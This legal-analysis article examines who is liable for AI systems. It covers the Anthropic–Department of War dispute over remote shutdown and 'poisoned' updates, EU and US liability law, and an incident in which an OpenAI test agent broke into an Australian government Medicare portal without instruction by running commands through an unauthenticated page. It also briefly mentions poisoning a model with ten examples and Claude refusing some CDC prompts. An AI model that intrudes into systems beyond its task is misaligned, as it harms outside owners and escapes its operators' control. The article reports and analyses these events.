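The Department first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude remotely. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March, in a declaration to the court, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were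 writing that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" and warning instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

Anthropic's account comes mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He said that the company only delivers the model to the Department or a contractor, and after that can't access, alter or shut it down, or see the prompts. The model doesn't change by itself. Updating it means training a replacement, which cloud companies and the Department test before anyone uses it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the two disputed restrictions on the Department's systems, so they existed only as written terms.

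On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed and set the designation aside (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). This is strong evidence that Anthropic lacked access to that deployment, since the government had every reason to point to a back door if it knew of one. Still, the finding rests on the company's own description and the government's failure to contradict it, and the order describes no independent inspection of the software. The court also observed that many suppliers of defence IT could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

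The latest ruling went the other way. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, a 2018 statute on procurement security. Anthropic had stated that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made the same point at the hearing in May. He saw little difference between the model in use and the one the Department would need three months later.

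The appeals court addressed the next copy of the model, so Anthropic's claim about the running copy still stands. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

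The judges' concern about new versions also applies to ordinary customers. A supplier can build refusals into a model before delivery, and the customer may discover them only when using the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial version rather than the one for national security users. Nobody had interfered with the model after delivery. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem once they learned of it.

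Whether a supplier can change or disable a private buyer's model depends on how the supplier packages it. Anthropic's evidence describes a copy in an isolated system that installs nothing by itself. A developer could disable a model that needs the developer's key, as under the Weight Custody Manifest, or one that expires with the subscription. Before signing, the law firm should ask whether the software ever contacts the supplier, what happens on the day the licence ends, and who decides when to install an update. It should also try the model for a week with the network cable unplugged. If the firm can keep the old version until it has tested the new one on its own contracts, the supplier can't change the model without the firm's agreement, though it can still stop supplying new versions.

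## Who is liable under the law, whatever the contract says

A contract binds only the companies that signed it. A person harmed by a model's answer has usually signed nothing with the model's developer, so general law determines whom that person can sue. Most of that law applies the same way wherever the model runs. Moving a model in-house mostly changes who else might share the cost and who has the records.

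Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on the website of a DIY shop in Lyon whether she can use two cleaning products together, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that she can. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and she spends a week in hospital. The shop may be using a hosted model, or an open-weight model on its own server.

### A business answers for its own chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused Moffatt's request for a refund.

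In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answer was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

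The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary and would probably persuade many of them. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, and the tribunal didn't need to know. The DIY shop couldn't expect to escape a similar claim by showing that the answer came from a provider's computers.

Professionals are in much the same position. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), after lawyers had cited cases that didn't exist, the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against reliable sources. The London law firm that summarises contracts would therefore have to answer to its client for an omitted cancellation clause, whether the model was hosted or self-hosted.

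### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Neither definition depends on whose computer runs the model.

A business can become a provider without training a model. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an organisation with its own branded chatbot has a provider's transparency duties. A DIY shop with such a chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, and the chatbot's output must carry a machine-readable mark identifying it as AI-generated. Most organisations will need their model provider's help with the mark, but a shop that runs a model it downloaded for free may have nobody to ask.

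Much stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the dates that now apply:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
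| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in areas such as recruitment, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

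A contract summariser or a shop's chatbot wouldn't normally count as high-risk. But under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the law firm opened a Paris office and used the same model to rank job applicants, then from December 2027 it would need documentation, risk management and human oversight for the ranking tool, whether the model was hosted or self-hosted.

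It could not produce all of that without information from the model's developer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The publisher of an open-weight general-purpose model therefore owes such an agreement, but a firm that has downloaded the model from a hub may find nobody willing to sign one. A customer of a hosted service can at least ask its account manager, although a developer can avoid part of the duty to cooperate by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

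Deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A firm that runs the model itself controls all of its logs, so moving in-house means it must keep more of them.

### When fine-tuning makes a user into a provider

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

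An organisation that modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the guidelines, this generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that the original training took. A common estimate of training compute C, for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

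C(original) ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

The threshold for a modification is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the law firm fine-tuned this model three times over on 5,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, it would train on 150 million tokens:

C(fine-tuning) ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸

The firm could do more than 30,000 times as much fine-tuning before it reached the threshold. If the firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took, it uses a third of 10²³ as the threshold instead, which is still far more than its fine-tuning would take. The guidelines set a higher fallback for the most powerful models. Even if the firm passed the threshold and became a provider, its duties would cover only its modification.

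This rule is a sensible way to allocate paperwork but a poor measure of danger. Paxton-Fear made a model write vulnerable code with only ten poisoned examples, and her work would have fallen far below the threshold.

The Act also exempts publishers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, as long as the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. Publishers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

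The exemption applies only to models with an open licence. The guidelines exclude licences with conditions that depend on the number of users, so Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users would disqualify Llama 4. Awkwardly, the exemption removes the publisher's duty to give users who download a qualifying model information that a paying customer would receive.

None of these rules provides compensation to injured customers. Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

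### Product liability in the EU

The customer has a better way to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

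The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether people download it or use it over a network, so hosted and local chatbots have the same status. The manufacturer can be the company that developed the product or one that put its own name on it, so the DIY shop would probably count as the manufacturer of its branded chatbot. The developer of a defective component, such as the model, may also be liable, in which case the customer could claim full compensation from either company.

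The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service is harder to classify, and courts have not yet done so. They will also have to decide whether weights released without their training data are open-source software.

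If the exclusion applies, it protects only the publisher. A business that builds the free software into a commercial product can still be liable for a defect in that software. The shop would then have to pay for a flaw it didn't create and probably couldn't have found. It would have no claim under the directive against the model's makers.

A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so the "as is" clause in a free licence and the liability cap in a provider's terms don't reduce the customer's claim. They can still limit claims between the companies. Suppose the customer recovers €80,000 from the shop, which has paid its model provider €500 a month for a year. If a cap of 12 months' fees applies to the shop's claim against the provider, the shop can recover at most €6,000, or 7.5% of what it paid the customer.

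The customer would do better to sue the provider as well, since the cap doesn't affect her. The provider might then try to make the shop reimburse it, under the kind of indemnity found in providers' standard terms.

The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. Only individuals can claim. A company that loses money on a purchase because a summary omitted a clause can't recover it under the directive, and the law firm's client would have to rely on its contract with the firm or on negligence law.

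The shop could also argue that its chatbot supplied bad information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in the 2021 *Krone* case, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

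A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software produces the sentence instead of just carrying it. The customer would argue that a program that recommends dangerous mixtures doesn't work safely. This seems the better argument, but until a court accepts it, it is uncertain whether the directive covers every harmful answer.

She would also need evidence about how the chatbot works. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose the evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, or if technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove and she shows that a defect is likely. These rules could help her a great deal, since nobody can identify a defect just by reading the model's weights.

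Moving to local hosting affects who is responsible for updates. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is within its control. A provider controls the model it hosts. When a shop downloads a model instead, the shop decides what runs on its server, so the publisher can reasonably argue that it lost control of the copy.

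### Personal data

Responsibilities under data protection law change noticeably when a model moves in-house. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version distinguish controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. When the law firm sends contracts with people's names and signatures to a hosted model, the firm is normally a controller and the provider its processor. The two must have a written contract that limits what the provider does with the data.

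A person harmed by a breach of these rules can claim compensation. A processor is liable only if it broke the duties the law sets for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If the firm and its provider are both responsible for the same harm, the injured person can claim full compensation from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. A provider that secretly used the contracts for its own purposes would become a controller for that use and lose the limited liability of a processor.

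If the firm runs the model on its own server, there is no processor, so nobody shares the firm's liability for a leak. If it rents the server from a cloud company, that company is normally a processor, even though the firm chooses the model and all the software.

The firm would also have to explain its security. In December 2023, in a case that followed a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as harm. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, but they may consider it. A firm with one IT administrator and an unpatched server would find it hard to prove that its measures were appropriate.

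Data protection law may apply to the weights themselves. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. The Board also expects organisations that deploy another developer's model to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. A self-hosting firm holds a copy of the weights, so if personal data can be extracted from them, the firm may be storing data about strangers as well as about its clients.

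### Banks and the Digital Operational Resilience Act

Banks in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers the technology that financial companies depend on. A bank that buys a hosted model has to list the arrangement in a register, include certain terms in the contract and, if the model supports a critical function, plan how it would end the arrangement. For critical functions, the terms must include rights of access and audit, which a model provider's standard terms might not grant. The bank remains fully responsible to its regulator.

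When the bank downloads a free model and runs it on its own hardware, most of these third-party duties don't apply to the weights, because the publisher isn't providing an ongoing service. The rest of DORA still applies, so the bank has to manage the risks of its own systems, test them and report major incidents to its regulator. If the model stopped working, the bank would have to find the cause itself.

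Few banks could remove third parties altogether. If a bank buys support for its inference software or rents a data centre, it again has third-party duties for that supplier. A paid licence for a proprietary model usually belongs in the register, since the official template lists software licensing as a type of service. DORA also applies to a technology company within the bank's group, so a bank can't avoid the rules by moving the server to a subsidiary.

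DORA therefore gives banks a modest incentive to run models themselves. But a bank that does so loses the contractual audit rights and incident reports that DORA would have required from a provider, and has to gather equivalent evidence itself.

### Negligence, products and agents in American law

The United States has no general statute on liability for AI, so courts apply older rules, which vary by state. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but courts disagree about whether software is a product.

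A federal court in Florida accepted that argument at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the company's app. In May 2025 the judge let product liability claims proceed over the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component of the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the theory.

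The ruling on Google suggests that a person injured by a hosted model may be able to sue a supplier behind the company whose name is on the chatbot. An American court might likewise consider the missing safety check in the Lyon case separately from the sentence the chatbot produced.

In the same month, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court noted the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. The journalist hadn't believed or published the answer, so nobody had relied on it. A customer with damaged lungs would have a much stronger claim.

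The warnings still matter for anyone who hosts a model. A provider's app shows its own warning, but a downloaded model comes without one on screen. If the DIY shop does not add one, it gives up an argument that helped OpenAI.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns agency, the law on acting for someone else. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, on the basis that they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants too. The case had not reached trial by early 2026, and these rulings don't establish that the software discriminated.

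Under this theory, the agent is Workday the company, not its software, because American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it. If an employer ran its own screening model, no outside company would be in Workday's position, and rejected applicants could probably sue only the employer.

California has also barred the argument that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers a business that fine-tunes a free model as well as the model's developer. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, so neither is automatically liable.

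### The Medicare portal incident

Some victims never chose to use a model. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* argues that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into an outside company without being instructed to. That overstates the uncertainty for civil claims, where a court can ask whether the people who ran the agent took reasonable care. The claim fits criminal law better, because many offences require intent. Both issues arose in Australia in 2026.

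On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. Services Australia, which runs the website, had no part in the test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

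The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. It then found that the Medicare website's server would carry out instructions sent through a public page without asking for a password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

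OpenAI's security team had documented the agent's breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI disclosed it on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public reports of security problems. Staff at Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

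A standard OpenAI contract would have made little difference. OpenAI promises to tell its business customers promptly if their personal data are breached, but here the affected system belonged to an outsider, and personal data don't appear to have been involved.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

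OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would in future notify affected parties immediately. That change had already had some effect. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the week before, OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

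On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reports that the review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which a company could commit if it developed a model that did something harmful and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

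*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that it was still unclear in November whether the breach had broken any Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that it broke none, but the site compiles its stories from other outlets' reports. The HeadTopics article also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

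So far, Australia has received an apology, technical help and promises of faster notice. These accounts mention no payment, fine or criminal charge. The government could in theory sue for negligence, but its main loss was probably the staff time it spent on the investigation, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. New legislation is due in 2027.

It was at least clear that OpenAI had run the agent, because it had developed the model, operated the computers and given the agent its task. If a private company had run an open-weight agent on its own server, that company would have been the obvious target for legal action. The proposed offence might also apply to the model's developer, though it is hard to say which steps would be reasonable for a developer that can't see or stop a downloaded copy.

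In that case, the breach might have gone undiscovered. The Australian systems hadn't detected it, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI had kept records of its tests and later searched them. A company that keeps no logs of its own agent couldn't find a breach this way, so the victim wouldn't know whom to sue.

### One wrong answer under two arrangements

The injured customer in Lyon has the same claim against the shop whether the model is hosted or self-hosted. If it is hosted, she may also be able to sue a provider that can afford to pay. If the shop runs a model it downloaded for free, the publisher may fall outside the directive or be hard to pursue through a French court.

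Her lawyers will want to ask the same model the same question again. If the shop runs the model locally, it can do that years later with a saved copy of the weights, the system prompt and the settings. The provider of a hosted model may have retired it by then and deleted its logs on schedule. The shop should save its own record of each conversation whether the model is hosted or local, but with a local model it has to preserve all the evidence it may need to defend itself.

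| | Hosted model | Free open-weight model on the shop's server |
|---|---|---|
| Liable to the customer | The shop; possibly the provider, as maker of a defective component | The shop; possibly the publisher, but only if it released the model commercially |
| Effect of contract terms on her product liability claim | None | None |
| Who can recover from whom | The shop from the provider, usually up to a cap; the provider from the shop, if the shop promised an indemnity | The shop from a contractor or insurer, if it has one; rarely from the publisher |
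| Record of the conversation | The shop, if it kept one; the provider until it deletes its logs | The shop, if it kept one |
| Exact weights and settings | The provider | The shop, if it saved them |
| Training data and test results | The developer | The developer, apart from anything it has published |
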